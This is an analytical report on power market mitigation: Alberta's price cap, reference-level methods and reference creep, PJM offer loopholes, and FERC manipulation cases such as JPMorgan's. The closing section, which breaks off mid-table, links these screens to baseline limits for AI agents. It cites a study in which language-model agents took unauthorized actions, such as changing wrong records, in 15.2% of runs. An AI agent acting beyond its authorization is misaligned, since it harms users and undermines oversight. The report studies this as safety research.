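Alberta MSA's *Report on interim market power mitigation measures* (2026) covers the first 18 months of two measures, a cap and orders for plants to run. The province's market surveillance administrator (MSA) had recommended both, so it was partly judging its own work. It estimates that together they lowered the average price by 14%, from $54.37 to $46.96. The cap was in force for only nine days, in July 2024, so the orders probably account for most of the reduction. The operator gave 155 orders, but the MSA estimates that no more than 36% came when a plant could have run profitably without one. The rest may have helped reliability, but they were not needed to mitigate market power.

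During those nine days, large firms lowered even the offers already below $125. They also moderately raised some offers from plants the cap did not cover. When spare supply was between 500 and 1,000 MW, the price averaged $78.46, compared with $238.73 earlier in the month. The end of a heat wave explains some of the difference. In the one severe shortage under the cap, the price still reached $843.15, so the cap did not suppress scarcity pricing.

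The standard plant's earnings before and after the measures bear on the argument about investment.

| Year | Standard plant's earnings as a share of its annual fixed costs |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 386% |
| 2023 | 327% |
| 2024 | 133% |
| 2025 | 68% |

High prices preceded new construction. Companies added nearly 5,000 MW in less than two years, which the Alberta MSA takes as a strong sign that new competitors can discipline market power over time. But customers had paid more than three times the standard plant's fixed costs for two years in a row. The MSA calculates that the cap would have applied in every month from April 2022 to November 2023 if it had existed. The cap never took effect in 2025 because new supply had lowered prices, so that year's shortfall does not show that the cap deters investment.

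Market structure still mattered. After two large firms merged, the biggest supplier became more pivotal when supply was tight, although new wind and solar plants had made it less pivotal at other times.

Alberta's cap requires a cost estimate only for the standard plant, whereas reference levels require one for every plant. Market participants have objected even to that single estimate, so the operator has promised to study what a new plant costs.

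## Whether reference levels can be accurate and hard to manipulate

People who want tighter margins and people who object to screening altogether disagree partly about how far to trust reference levels. The screen compares offers with these estimates, and the operator replaces any offer that fails with the plant's reference level. Suppose a plant in one of New England's constrained areas costs $60 per megawatt-hour (MWh) to run. If its reference level is $80, the owner can ask $105 without failing the conduct test. If its reference level is $35, the limit is $52.50, so an honest offer of $60 fails and the operator may make the owner sell at a loss. Reference levels have to be more accurate when the margins are tighter.

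Sellers know their own costs best, but they gain by overstating them. An operator can use the costs that sellers report, or figures that are harder to distort but may be wrong for a particular plant.

### Four ways to set a reference level

*Redesigning Automated Market Power Mitigation in Electricity Markets* (Adelowo and Bohland, 2022) compared the rules of four US operators as they stood in 2019 and 2020 and found four methods.

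| Method | Calculation | What the seller can influence |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted offers | Mean or median of the plant's accepted offers over 90 days, adjusted for fuel prices | Its own offers |
| Past prices | Mean or median of the lowest 25% of LMPs (50% in New York) in hours when the plant ran over 90 days, adjusted for fuel prices | The local price, if the plant often sets it |
| Documented costs | Fuel, emissions, maintenance and opportunity costs | The figures it reports |
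| Negotiation (California only) | The seller proposes a level, which the operator accepts or bargains over | The proposal and the evidence for it |

New England, New York and the Midcontinent ISO based reference levels on accepted offers by default. A plant with many rivals has to offer close to its cost to be sure of running, so the operator can estimate that cost from its accepted offers without inspecting its accounts. This works only if the offers come from hours when the plant had competition, and the operators defined those hours differently. New England counted any hour in which the plant ran because its offer was cheap enough, even if the seller had market power. The Midcontinent ISO counted only hours without congestion. New York's tariff referred to competitive periods without defining them, although it excluded nights, weekends, holidays and offers below $15.

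Past prices are harder for one seller to distort. The reference level is the average of the lowest quarter of prices, so a seller would have to raise prices in the hours when market power is usually weakest. But those prices may not reflect the plant's own cost. If they average $35, a plant that costs $20 to run has a reference level of $35.

The cost method can be the most accurate if the data are right. Leaving out emissions and opportunity costs, the calculation for a gas plant is

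reference level = fuel burned per MWh × fuel price + maintenance cost per MWh

A plant that burns 8 million BTU per megawatt-hour, pays $5 per million BTU and spends $3 on maintenance has a cost of $43 per megawatt-hour. If its owner reports 8.8 million BTU and $6, the reference level becomes $55.80. Adelowo and Bohland write that regulators cannot verify all the data sellers disclose. They also cite a 2019 report in which PJM's monitor criticized how sellers there reported their costs. According to Bansal and colleagues, evidence that firms manipulated prices despite cost-based reference levels has led to system-wide policies for mitigating market power.

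The method used to calculate a reference level can matter as much as the data. Some rules rank the methods, while others let the seller choose, which gives the seller an incentive to pick the one that produces the highest reference level.

### How far the estimates miss

Adelowo and Bohland tested New York's version of the accepted-offer method on 89 coal and gas plants in Spain and Portugal. They calculated reference levels for the week of December 4–10, 2017, from offers going back to September 5. They compared these levels with engineering estimates of each plant's cost, which they treated as the true cost. They based the estimates on the plant's efficiency, fuel and carbon prices, typical maintenance costs and taxes.

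They also tried three alternatives. The table gives the errors per megawatt-hour. In the second column of figures, a plus sign means the reference levels were too high on average.

| Method | Average size of error | Average error with sign | Largest error | Plants covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted offers | €11.52 | +€6.11 | €67.76 | 82 |
| Best response | €8.92 | +€2.71 | €36.76 | 85 |
| Accepted offers, without start-up costs | €7.27 | +€0.39 | €61.57 | 72 |
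| Clustering | €2.77 | −€1.57 | €9.50 | 89 |

The plants cost a little over €50 per megawatt-hour to run on average, so the error in New York's method was more than a fifth of the cost. Half the plants had errors below €7, but a few had reference levels that were far too high. An error of €67.76 would give a plant that costs €50 to run a reference level of almost €118, so its owner could more than double its price without failing any test.

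Past offers can differ from cost for reasons unrelated to market power. Owners in Spain and Portugal often offered power at almost nothing to keep a plant running, or close to the price cap of €180.30 to keep it off. The two economists therefore excluded offers below €20 or above €125, about a third of the data. Some owners also offered coal power below cost, probably because they had contracted to supply customers with more power than they were selling in the auction and so gained from a low price. A reference level based on those offers would be too low once the contracts ended.

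The best-response method works backwards from an offer to the cost that would make it the most profitable choice. In simplified form, the formula is

cost = offer price − (sales − quantity under contract) / sales lost per €1 increase in price

Suppose a firm offers power at €60 per MWh and sells 1,000 MWh in an hour, 800 of which it had already sold by contract. Raising its price by €1 would bring in €200 more on the 200 MWh not under contract, but the firm would lose 20 MWh of sales. If €60 is the price that maximizes its profit, the €200 gain must equal the profit on the 20 MWh lost. That profit is therefore €10 per MWh, so the firm's cost must be €50 per MWh.

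This method assumes that firms choose their offers well. The operator also has to know their contracts, which Adelowo and Bohland had to estimate. The calculation uses current offers, so a firm that understands it can influence its reference level immediately.

The third method keeps New York's formula but removes offers that may include the cost of starting the plant. If a start costs €10,000 and the owner expects to sell 500 MWh, it may add €20 per MWh to its offer. The economists therefore used only hours in which the owner had offered some of the plant's output below €30 per MWh, a sign that the plant was already running. This lowered the average error but left too little data to set a reference level for 17 of the 89 plants.

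Clustering also removes those offers, but then pools the rest from similar plants. An algorithm sorted the plants by efficiency and size into four groups: large coal, small coal, large gas and small gas. Each group's reference level came from its members' pooled offers, so one plant's unusual offers had little effect, and a plant with no recent offers could still have a reference level.

The €2.77 error probably makes clustering look better than it would be in practice. The algorithm grouped plants by efficiency, and efficiency also determined much of the engineering estimate. For some plants, the economists had to use the average efficiency of plants built in the same year, and they gave all plants burning the same fuel the same maintenance cost. The actual costs of plants with similar size and efficiency may differ more than these estimates do, and a shared reference level would miss those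 differences.

Even so, accuracy affects how tight a margin can be. In these results, the largest underestimate was €21.48 with New York's method and less than €10 with clustering. With a €20 margin, an honest offer could therefore fail the conduct test under New York's method but not under clustering. New York's margin on Staten Island was only $9.68 in May 2024. If the operator's estimates there were as far off as the Iberian ones, many honest offers could fail.

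Adelowo and Bohland also simulated mitigation for the week, using clustering and a conduct and impact margin of €20 or 50%. The model replaced offers in 4 of 168 hours. In those hours, buyers' surplus rose by 25.6%, and the combined benefit to buyers and sellers by about 6.5%. But the simulation compares clustering with no mitigation, so it does not show how much buyers would gain if an operator that already screens offers switched to better reference levels. It also holds the original offers fixed.

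### Reference creep

Sellers in the Iberian market had no reason to manipulate their reference levels in 2017, because the market did not screen offers in this way. A screen gives sellers a reason, because the offers accepted today determine how much they may ask in the next few months. They can raise their own reference levels step by step through offers that pass the tests, a practice called reference creep.

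Suppose a plant costs $60 to run, its reference level is the mean of its accepted offers over the past 90 days, and the conduct margin is $25. If the reference level starts at $60, the owner can offer up to $85. If the operator accepts every offer at that price for 90 days, the reference level rises to $85 and the limit to $110. After another 90 days of accepted offers at $110, the reference level is $110 and the limit is $135, and no offer has failed a test.

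The size of this effect depends on the share of accepted offers that the owner can mark up. The table assumes that the owner offers the rest at cost and that the operator updates the reference level every 90 days.

| | 20% of offers at the limit | 60% at the limit | 100% at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $60.00 | $60.00 | $60 |
| After 90 days | $65.00 | $75.00 | $85 |
| After 180 days | $66.00 | $84.00 | $110 |
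| After 270 days | $66.20 | $89.40 | $135 |
| After 360 days | $66.24 | $92.64 | $160 |
| Eventually | $66.25 | $97.50 | No ceiling |

With a fixed dollar margin, the reference level settles at

cost + margin × share / (1 − share)

where the share is the fraction of accepted offers made at the limit. Offers at cost keep pulling the mean down, so a seller that can mark up only a few of its offers soon stops gaining. A seller that can mark up nearly all of them can keep going until customers or rivals stop it. If the operator updates the reference level every day, the climb is faster, because each small increase raises the limit for the next day's offer.

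The owner does not always need market power to start raising its reference level. If more expensive plants are setting the price at $90, the owner can offer at $85, still run and still receive $90. Its only risk is losing a profitable sale if the price falls below $85. Once the reference level has risen to $85, the owner can offer at $110 when a transmission line fills up and gives it market power.

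Competition limits this tactic. When rivals keep the price near $60, the operator rejects offers at $85, and rejected offers do not count towards the mean. This probably explains why sellers in Shawhan and colleagues' laboratory market could push prices well above cost only when they had a lot of market power in uncongested periods. The benchmark was based on offers from those periods. The researchers think sellers may have this much market power in uncongested periods in many parts of the world.

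The experiment shows that people can learn to defeat this kind of benchmark, but not how often power companies do it. A company may not know which of its plants will be needed months later, and the market monitor can see its offers rising. However, Adelowo and Bohland found no measures in any of the four operators' tariffs to detect or correct for reference creep.

The formula can provide some protection. New York's method, as the two economists apply it, uses the lower of the mean and the median. If the owner in the example marks up 20% of its offers, the median and the reference level both stay at $60. The owner must mark up more than half of its offers to gain anything. In the 60% column, the median is the price of a marked-up offer, so the operator uses the mean and the reference level rises as shown.

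### Pooling similar plants

Clustering makes creep harder because a plant's own offers are only a small part of its benchmark. Suppose 20 similar plants, each costing $60, share a reference level based on the mean of all their offers. If the owner of one plant raises that plant's offers by $25, the shared level rises by only $1.25. If one owner had four of the plants and marked up all their offers, it would control 20% of the pool, so the reference level would follow the 20% column and settle at $66.25. With a separate benchmark for each plant, the owner's reference levels could rise by $25 every 90 days.

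Pooling also makes manipulation easier to see, since an owner would have to explain why its plant's offers are so much higher than those of other plants of the same type. Adelowo and Bohland argue that firms would need to coordinate closely to raise the reference level.

That may be a weaker safeguard in a concentrated market. Six companies produced all the coal-fired power in the Iberian sample. An owner that raises a shared reference level also raises the limit for its rivals, so they all gain from higher offers. They could follow each other's increases without an explicit agreement. The Iberian data are not a test of this, because the firms there were not trying to raise a reference level.

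A shared benchmark also ignores cost differences between plants. If two plants cost $50 and $70 to run and share a reference level of $60, the cheaper plant can bid $10 further above its cost than it could with its own reference level, and the more expensive plant $10 less. The operator has to keep the margin wide enough for the most expensive plant in each group, which lets the others raise their prices further.

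### When gas prices move quickly

A 90-day average of offers is of little use if the price of gas has doubled since last week. Operators therefore adjust past offers for changes in fuel prices, but the tariffs that Adelowo and Bohland read do not specify exactly how. For their own test, Adelowo and Bohland calculated the plant efficiency at which each past offer would equal cost, then used that efficiency to calculate the cost at current fuel prices.

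This adjustment magnifies any markup in the original offer. Suppose a plant turns half the energy in its fuel into electricity, fuel and carbon together cost €20 per megawatt-hour of fuel, and other costs are €3 per megawatt-hour of electricity. The plant's true cost is €43 per megawatt-hour of electricity. If the owner offered at €53, the calculation treats the plant as 40% efficient. When fuel and carbon rise to €30, the true cost becomes €63, but the adjusted offer is €78. The markup has grown from €10 to €15 without any action by the owner.

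New England also lets a seller submit the fuel price it expects to pay, which it must prove afterwards. ISO-NE accepts such a price only if it is above the monitor's own figure by at least 10% or $2.50 per million BTU, whichever is lower. The conduct margin has to cover smaller differences. For a plant that burns 8 million BTU per megawatt-hour, these could make the reference level almost $20 too low, which is within the $25 ceiling on the margin in constrained areas. For an older plant that burns 12 million BTU, the reference level could be almost $30 too low when gas is very expensive, so an honest offer could fail. Its owner would have to ask the monitor to change the fuel price instead.

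The proof must show what the seller expected to pay in an arm's-length purchase, so a company can't raise its reference level by buying gas from its own subsidiary at an inflated price.

Sellers can also exploit the choice of fuel at plants that can burn either gas or oil. ISO-NE calculates the reference level from the fuel named in the offer. If that fuel costs more than 1.75 times as much as the other, the owner has five business days to explain the choice and prove that the plant burned the named fuel. Otherwise, the operator bases the plant's payment on the reference level for the cheaper fuel.

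If gas costs $10 per million BTU and oil costs $18, the ratio is 1.8 and the owner must provide proof. If oil costs $17, the ratio is 1.7 and the owner doesn't have to. But for a plant that burns 8 million BTU per megawatt-hour, naming oil as its fuel would still raise the fuel part of its reference level from $80 to $136 per megawatt-hour. A false statement could lead to an investigation, but the automatic check would not catch it.

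### Batteries and reservoirs

For a battery or a hydroelectric dam with a reservoir, the main cost of selling power now is often the opportunity cost of not selling it later. No invoice can prove this cost, because it depends on a future price. *It's in the Data* (Adelowo and Bohland, 2023) describes hydropower operators as betting on whether prices will be higher later, and excludes hydropower from its tests for this reason.

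Suppose a battery in a constrained area charged overnight at $20 per megawatt-hour and loses 15% of the energy it stores. Each megawatt-hour it sells therefore cost $23.53 to store. At 3 p.m. the price is $60, and the owner expects $150 at 7 p.m. If the battery cannot recharge before then, even an owner with no market power should not sell in the afternoon for less than $150.

A reference level based only on the cost of charging would set the battery's limit at about $35. An offer of $150 would fail the conduct test, and it would also fail the impact test if selling the battery's power at 3 p.m. would lower the price from $60 to $30. The operator would then discharge the battery in the afternoon instead of running plants that cost at most $60, and would have to run a plant costing about $150 in the evening. This mistake would waste at least $90 per megawatt-hour, and the owner would receive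 $30 instead of $150.

The operator could avoid this by including the owner's forecast in the reference level, but an owner that wants to withhold can forecast a higher price. The forecast is hard to check afterwards. If there is a 10% chance that the evening price will be $1,000 and a 90% chance that it will be $60, the expected price is $154. An honest owner that uses this figure will seem to have exaggerated on nine days out of ten. Only a long record of forecasts could show whether they were biased.

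If the operator made its own forecast, the seller would no longer have this choice, but the forecast could still include the effect of the seller's market power on prices. Suppose a company owns many batteries, and the evening price would be $100 if all of them sold their power but $150 if the company held some back. If the company held some back on past evenings, a forecast based on those evenings would be $150. The operator would then treat a price raised by withholding as a legitimate cost of selling in the afternoon.

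Reservoirs raise the same problem over months. In spring, a full reservoir may have to spill any water it does not use, so the owner gains nothing by holding water back and may offer power at $15. By late summer, the water may be scarce and worth $80, but a reference level based on the previous 90 days of offers would still be close to $15. Even New England's general margin would then set the limit at about $60, and an honest offer of $80 would fail the conduct test. After heavy autumn rain, the reference level would still reflect the dry season and let the owner charge far more than the water is worth. Adjusting for fuel prices cannot correct either error, and pooling helps little when one reservoir is full and another of the same size is nearly empty.

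## How firms profit from what the screens do not test

Even a perfect reference level constrains only the parts of an offer that the operator compares with it. A plant's owner also decides how the offer price rises with output, how flexibly the plant will run, whether to offer it at all, and what to trade in other markets. If a limit on one of these choices leads firms to exploit another, the operator may find few violations while buyers pay as much as before.

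### Price curves that cross

When a seller in PJM fails the three-pivotal-supplier test, the operator uses the seller's cost-based offer only if the software ranks it as cheaper than the seller's market-based offer. The market-based offer may be as high as $1,000 per megawatt-hour, and the seller can influence the ranking.

In the real-time market, the software ranks offers by a formula that FERC's *Order on Section 206 Proceeding* (2023) sets out:

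dispatch cost = offer price at minimum output × minimum output + hourly no-load cost

The formula leaves out the price of any output above the plant's minimum. Suppose a plant costs $40 per megawatt-hour to run and can produce between 100 and 300 MW. With the 10% allowance, its cost-based offer is $44 for all output. Its market-based offer is $38 for the first 100 MW and $90 for the rest, so the two price curves cross. Excluding the no-load cost, which is the same in both offers, the cost-based offer has a dispatch cost of $4,400 and the market-based offer $3,800, so PJM runs the plant on the market-based offer. If the grid then needs 200 MW from the plant, the price rises to $90 instead of $44, and the owner earns $10,000 an hour instead of $800. At worst, the grid needs only the first 100 MW and the owner loses $200 an hour.

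PJM's day-ahead software compares the cost of whole schedules, so it would catch this offer if PJM expected to need 200 MW. But PJM often schedules such plants only up to the point where the markup begins, according to Monitoring Analytics' *Markup Switch Analysis* (2024). The market-based offer is cheaper up to that point, so PJM accepts it. If demand turns out higher the next day, the plant moves into the expensive part of its offer curve.

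A markup on only the last few megawatts can escape even a comparison of whole schedules. Suppose the same plant offers 250 MW at $38 and the last 50 MW at $70, and its area needs all 300 MW. This market-based offer totals $13,000, compared with $13,200 for the cost-based offer. Choosing it would save PJM $200 in production costs but set the price at $70 instead of $44. If buyers in the area use 1,000 MW, they would pay an extra $26,000 an hour. Vistra, a large generating company, told FERC that sellers could not plan their offers this way because PJM compares them at the output it actually schedules. Even with that comparison, the problem in this example remains, because the software correctly finds the lowest production cost but buyers pay more.

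The parties dispute how often this happens. Monitoring Analytics told FERC in 2021 that 3.2% of the cases in which a unit set a day-ahead price, and 6.4% in real time, involved units whose owners had failed the test but whose offers still included a markup. A trade group, the PJM Power Providers Group, replied that the markup exceeded $5 in only 1% of day-ahead intervals and 2% of real-time ones. PJM said that since January 2021 it had run only nine units, for a total of 12 hours, on inflexible market-based offers when another of their offers would have been cheaper. PJM's count concerns production costs, so it does not show whether prices were competitive.

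### Inflexible operating limits

Market-based offers also let sellers avoid most limits on how inflexible their plants may be. PJM caps each plant's minimum run time, its minimum time off between runs, and the notice it needs before starting. These caps apply to cost-based offers and to a special version of market-based offers that PJM considers during emergencies and weather alerts, but not to other market-based offers.

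Suppose the grid needs a plant from 4 p.m. to 10 p.m. on two consecutive days. If the plant must stay off for eight hours between runs, PJM can shut it down overnight. If the owner specifies 20 hours, the plant cannot return until 6 p.m. on the second day. PJM must then do without it for two hours or keep it running for the 18 hours between the two periods. If the plant produces 100 MW during those 18 hours and offers its power at $40 per MWh, while the market price averages $30, buyers pay an extra $18,000 to keep it on. Monitoring Analytics argues that PJM's day-ahead software can miss such costs because it considers only one day at a time.

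For combined-cycle plants, which use the waste heat from gas turbines to drive a steam turbine, minimum time on plus minimum time off averaged 16 hours in market-based offers and eight hours in offers that had to respect PJM's limits. Units that had failed the market power test and ran on inflexible offers received 87% of day-ahead make-whole payments in 2020. However, inflexible plants would need more of these payments even if nobody were abusing market power. The PJM Power Providers Group also pointed out that the payments in question came to less than $5 million, in a market worth tens of billions.

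Total make-whole payments in PJM have since grown from about $270 million in 2024 to $764.8 million in 2025, according to Monitoring Analytics. Over half of the 2025 total came in January, and two units at one plant, Chalk Point, received 22% of the year's payments. These totals do not separate out payments to sellers that had failed the test, so they neither confirm nor refute the accusation of abuse.

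FERC opened an investigation in June 2021 because it suspected sellers were avoiding mitigation. In November 2023 it ended this part of the case, citing insufficient evidence. The majority accepted that flexible operation can cause extra wear, and that a market-based offer cheaper than the cost-based one does not prove abuse. Commissioner Allison Clements dissented. She argued that requiring flexibility from sellers with market power would be a small burden, because mitigation affected at most 1.3% of PJM's energy in any year from 2018 to 2020. Other operators already replace such sellers' operating limits as well as their prices. She wanted a hearing to examine the market data, which only PJM and its monitor had.

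In the same order, FERC did close a related gap. PJM had let sellers change their operating limits on the day of operation, under a procedure that was in its manual but not its tariff. A seller with market power could have used this procedure to claim that its plant needed more notice to start. Sellers now have to document a physical problem, and may ask for only one exception each time the problem occurs. A staff shortage no longer counts as a reason. PJM said it would refer sellers that break these rules to FERC's Office of Enforcement.

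### A repair that waits for software

PJM eventually agreed to stop considering market-based offers from sellers that fail the test, largely because its software could not handle so many alternatives. PJM is replacing its market-clearing software with a version that can model each way of running a complex plant. A plant with two gas turbines and one steam turbine has at least six such configurations. With two offers for each, the software would have to consider at least 12 alternatives for that plant, or at least 18 in an emergency, and it has two and a half hours to produce the day-ahead results.

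In March 2024, PJM proposed to save time by using its real-time formula in the day-ahead market too. FERC rejected the proposal in April because of crossing curves, although five months earlier it had declined to order any change to the same formula in the real-time market. The burden of proof helps explain the different outcomes. To order a change in 2023, FERC needed evidence that the existing rules were unreasonable, whereas in 2024 PJM had to show that its new rules would protect buyers.

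PJM's *Revisions to the Schedule Selection Process for Offer Capped Resources* (2024) then proposed to run any plant whose owner fails the test only on its cost-based offer. This removes the choice that sellers exploit with crossing curves. Sellers that fail the test must also respect PJM's operating limits. FERC approved the change in October 2024 but let PJM wait for the new software. PJM had given a placeholder effective date of December 31, 9998.

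PJM (2025) says that it "has adopted" its monitor's recommendation, and that building the change into the old software would duplicate work. The monitor had asked for the change as soon as possible and still listed it as "Not adopted" in April 2026. In September 2025, *Next Generation Energy Markets Update* (Fernandez, 2025) gave mid-October as the target date for the day-ahead software. In March 2026, Monitoring Analytics wrote in its report on 2025 that the upgrades were years late and had "no firm expected implementation date". It warned that owners "can exercise market power even when they fail" the test, although it judged the energy market's results competitive overall.

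The new rule will not help when supply is short across the whole region, because PJM does not limit offers from sellers that are pivotal in the market as a whole.

### JPMorgan and make-whole payments

Firms can also profit from offers that are too low. FERC alleged that JPMorgan's energy trading company manipulated electricity markets in California and the Midwest from September 2010 to November 2012. In California, the company bid old plants that burned so much fuel that they could seldom compete. JD Supra's *FERC Approves Enforcement Settlement Regarding California Bidding Practices* describes the bids as uneconomic in themselves. JPMorgan expected them to lead California's operator to order the plants to run, which would entitle JPMorgan to make-whole payments.

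A simplified example with invented figures shows how a low offer can be profitable. A plant costs $60 per megawatt-hour to run at its minimum output of 100 MW, and the market price is $35. If the owner offered energy at cost, the plant would stay off. Suppose the software chooses plants by their energy price alone, and the make-whole formula covers a separate hourly fee of up to twice the cost of running at minimum output. The owner offers energy at $20, which passes a screen that tests only for high energy prices, and the software turns the plant on. Running it costs $6,000 an hour, but the owner claims a fee of $12,000. The market pays $3,500 and the make-whole payment covers the other $8,500, so the owner makes a profit of $6,000 an hour from a plant that should have been off.

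On July 30, 2013, FERC approved a settlement with a JPMorgan unit in its *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013). The unit agreed to pay $410 million, including a $285 million civil penalty and $125 million in returned profits, according to Mondo Visione's *Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, JP Morgan Unit Agree To $410 Million* (2013). ABF Journal reported that $124 million of the returned profits went to customers in California and $1 million to customers in the Midwest.

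JD Supra notes that JPMorgan's bids appeared to comply with the operator's tariff and that the payment formulas were "entirely objective". The firm could use these formulas to calculate what each bid would earn. FERC still treated the bids as part of a fraudulent scheme.

In 2011, California's operator also discovered a flaw in its make-whole formula that, combined with certain bidding practices, made customers overpay some plants. It changed the formula, recalculated past payments and expected to recover $52 million, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Grants CAISO's Request for Declaratory Order* (2013). Other operators test for such abuses directly. New York's impact test covers make-whole payments as well as prices, and the Midcontinent ISO's conduct tests include one for uneconomic production, as Rhodes and colleagues note.

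A seller can exploit the way an offer divides up its costs. Maxim Power's plant in Pittsfield, Massachusetts, had to run for at least four hours once it started. Maxim added a quarter of its start-up price to its hourly energy charge instead of charging for the start separately. If the plant ran for 12 hours and a start cost $20,000, Maxim would collect $60,000 for starting once. A test of the plant's total cost over the first four hours would not detect this, because the four-hour total is the same either way. Maxim agreed to return $4 million and pay another $4 million as a penalty, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Settlement with Maxim Power Resolving Market Manipulation Charges* (2016).

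These cases show that testing only part of an offer leaves room for abuse in the rest. But JPMorgan could have exploited make-whole payments even if nobody had screened high offers, so the cases do not show that screening caused the abuse. Showing that screening pushes abuse into the untested parts of offers would require evidence that such schemes became more common after an operator tightened its limits. PJM's crossing curves come closer to such evidence, because a low price at minimum output helps a seller keep its markup when it fails the test. But some owners may offer that low price just to avoid shutting down overnight.

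### Capacity that never reaches the auction

A firm that physically withholds capacity submits no offer for the operator to test. One response is a must-offer rule, which requires owners to offer the capacity they have. Until recently, PJM exempted wind, solar and storage from this rule in its capacity market.

The exemption mattered most for firms that also owned other plants. Suppose a firm has 2,000 MW and the capacity price is $200 per megawatt per day. It keeps 100 MW of exempt solar out of the auction, and the price rises to $230. The firm loses $20,000 a day on the solar but gains $57,000 on its other 1,900 MW. In January 2025 PJM's state regulators told FERC that the exemption cost consumers billions of dollars a year and exposed them to "the widespread exercise of market power" (OPSI, 2025).

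Owners had an honest reason to stay out, because a plant that sells capacity can face penalties if it fails to perform in an emergency, and a solar plant cannot produce at night. OPSI replied that this risk was remote, and that even another event like Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022 would cost owners only a small part of their annual revenue. The figure of billions includes the price effect of all the missing capacity, whatever the owners' motives, so it does not measure how much of the cost came from deliberate withholding.

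PA Environment Daily (2026) reports that PJM has since changed its tariff to state that an exemption is no defense against a claim of market power. By April 2026, PJM's market monitor listed demand response as the only remaining exception to the must-offer rule.

A must-offer rule makes it easier to spot missing capacity, but an owner can still report a false breakdown. Real breakdowns are common, so the number of outages alone is weak evidence of withholding. An investigator has to look at maintenance records, staff messages and whether the plant fails more often when its owner would profit. The operator usually cannot do this before the auction clears. The Midcontinent ISO sets numerical thresholds for physical withholding, but these can only identify suspicious cases, not make a plant produce power.

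### Trades in one market to profit in another

A trade that loses money on its own can be profitable if it moves the price of something else the firm owns. Suppose a trader has a contract that pays it the day-ahead price on 500 MW. The trader buys 50 MW in the day-ahead auction, which raises the price from $50 to $54, and sells the power back in real time at $50. It loses $200 an hour on the purchase but gains $2,000 on the contract. An operator that checks whether sellers ask too much would find no high offer to replace. If it looked only at the auction, the trader's losses would look like poor trading.

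Some schemes seek a payment for trading itself. According to Bracewell's *New Commission Approves City Power Manipulation Settlement*, FERC accused the trading firm City Power of making offsetting financial trades in PJM on the price difference between the same two places. Gains on one trade cancelled losses on the other, but both trades increased the firm's share of money that PJM was distributing to traders. PJM had that money because it charges more for energy lost along the wires than the losses cost.

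Firms can also get around the screens through the gas market, because many power plants buy their fuel through the same pipelines. Rhodes and colleagues modeled a company that owned two gas plants on a small power grid. The company raised the first plant's gas bid from $3.50 to $3.60 per million BTU and ordered more gas than that plant needed. This left the second plant with only 14 of the 19 units of gas it had requested. Because the second plant produced less, the power price at its location rose. The company went from losing $2,644 to earning $292, even after paying for gas it did not burn.

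No power offer had changed, so a conduct test would not have flagged anything. In another version, the first plant also raised its power offer to $80. The price at the second plant rose to $150, and the company's profit rose to $65,867. With a reference level of $22.50, the general conduct limit was $90, so the $80 offer also passed.

The larger profit depends on that loose limit. In one of New England's constrained areas, the same plant's limit would be $33.75, so an offer of $80 would fail. The smaller profit would remain even with a zero margin, because it comes entirely from the gas market. These are constructed examples on very small networks, so they show that the strategy can work but not that any company uses it. On a larger test network, coordinated bids raised power prices from $25 to as much as $40, but Rhodes and colleagues found the bids hard to identify as anticompetitive. They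 hope to develop a test that covers both markets, which would need data that power and gas operators now hold separately.

### The anti-manipulation rule

US law deals with schemes that the screens miss mainly through FERC's anti-manipulation rule. In 2005, after the California crisis, Congress gave the commission the power to make this rule, which prohibits fraud and deception in connection with the electricity and gas transactions FERC regulates. FERC interprets fraud to include actions meant to interfere with a well-functioning market, so a bid can break the rule even if the tariff allows it. The 2005 law set the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation per day, an amount that rises with inflation. FERC can also make a firm return its profits from the violation.

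Many cases start with a referral from a market monitor or an operator. California's operator questioned JPMorgan about its bids on March 25, 2011, and told the firm that month that it intended to refer the matter to FERC (FERC 2012). The conduct covered by the settlement continued for another 20 months, and FERC approved the settlement eight months after it ended. An automated screen is far faster, but it works only on conduct that its designers anticipated.

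Because investigators do not catch every scheme, a penalty has to exceed the profit by enough to make up for the cases they miss. If p is the chance of being caught, and a firm that is caught must return its profit and pay a penalty, then

expected gain = (1 − p) × profit − p × penalty

Manipulation is no longer profitable once the probability of detection, p, exceeds profit / (profit + penalty). Applying this formula to three settlements gives the threshold for each. The figures for two companies owned by AES, another power producer, come from FERC.

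| Settlement | Profit returned | Penalty | Chance of detection needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan, 2013 | $125 million | $285 million | 30% |
| Maxim, 2016 | $4 million | $4 million | 50% |
| AES companies, 2023 | $2.97 million | $3.03 million | About 50% |

The calculation assumes that the returned money was the whole profit, and it leaves out legal costs and damage to a firm's reputation, which would add to deterrence. Still, a penalty equal to the profit deters a firm that cares only about money if it expects to be caught at least half the time. Nobody knows how often firms are actually caught, because undetected schemes produce no cases to count.

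Firms can also contest FERC's penalties, as City Power did by choosing to have a federal court consider its case afresh. The court refused to dismiss the case, but it also refused to rule for FERC without a trial and rejected FERC's narrow view of the firm's rights in court. The two sides later settled.

### Whether screens would work without it

The screens depend on information that sellers supply, including their fuel costs, operating limits and breakdowns. Without a penalty for lying, a seller whose high offer would fail the screen could report that its plant was broken. Physical withholding would then replace economic withholding, and buyers would pay the same high price. Enforcement makes such false reports riskier for the seller.

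Some penalties do not require a fraud case. New England, for example, bars a seller from using the fast fuel-price procedure after it makes a claim it does not prove. Must-offer rules and limits on operating terms also remove choices that a seller could abuse. But a power market's operator cannot withdraw a company's right to buy gas, and it may not know what contracts a trader holds elsewhere. The only general safeguard against schemes that involve other markets is an authority that can demand records from several markets and judge them together.

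Enforcement is weakest against conduct that has a plausible honest explanation. FERC penalized JPMorgan for bids that appeared to follow the rules, but it would not treat PJM sellers' inflexible offers as proof of market power, because running a plant flexibly has real costs. Fraud penalties give PJM's buyers little protection against such offers, so they depend on a change to the screen.

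## The case for limiting AI agents by comparison with a baseline

A grid operator can restrain a generating firm with a reference level and a margin, without fully describing a good power system. Some AI researchers propose similarly limiting how far an agent can depart from a benchmark, such as what a careful person would do or what would happen if the agent did nothing. Designers would then not have to write down everything people value.

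Comparison with a baseline is attractive because an agent can finish its task and still do damage that nobody thought to forbid. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models as agents on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. In 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, the agent did something unauthorized, such as contacting the wrong person or changing the wrong record. The rate was 38.8% when the request was ambiguous. Among runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8% included an unauthorized change.

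Each part of the power market screen has rough counterparts among methods for AI agents.

| Part of the screen | What the operator does | Similar methods for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct test | Compares the offer with a reference level | Penalties for leaving a reference policy; quantilizers |
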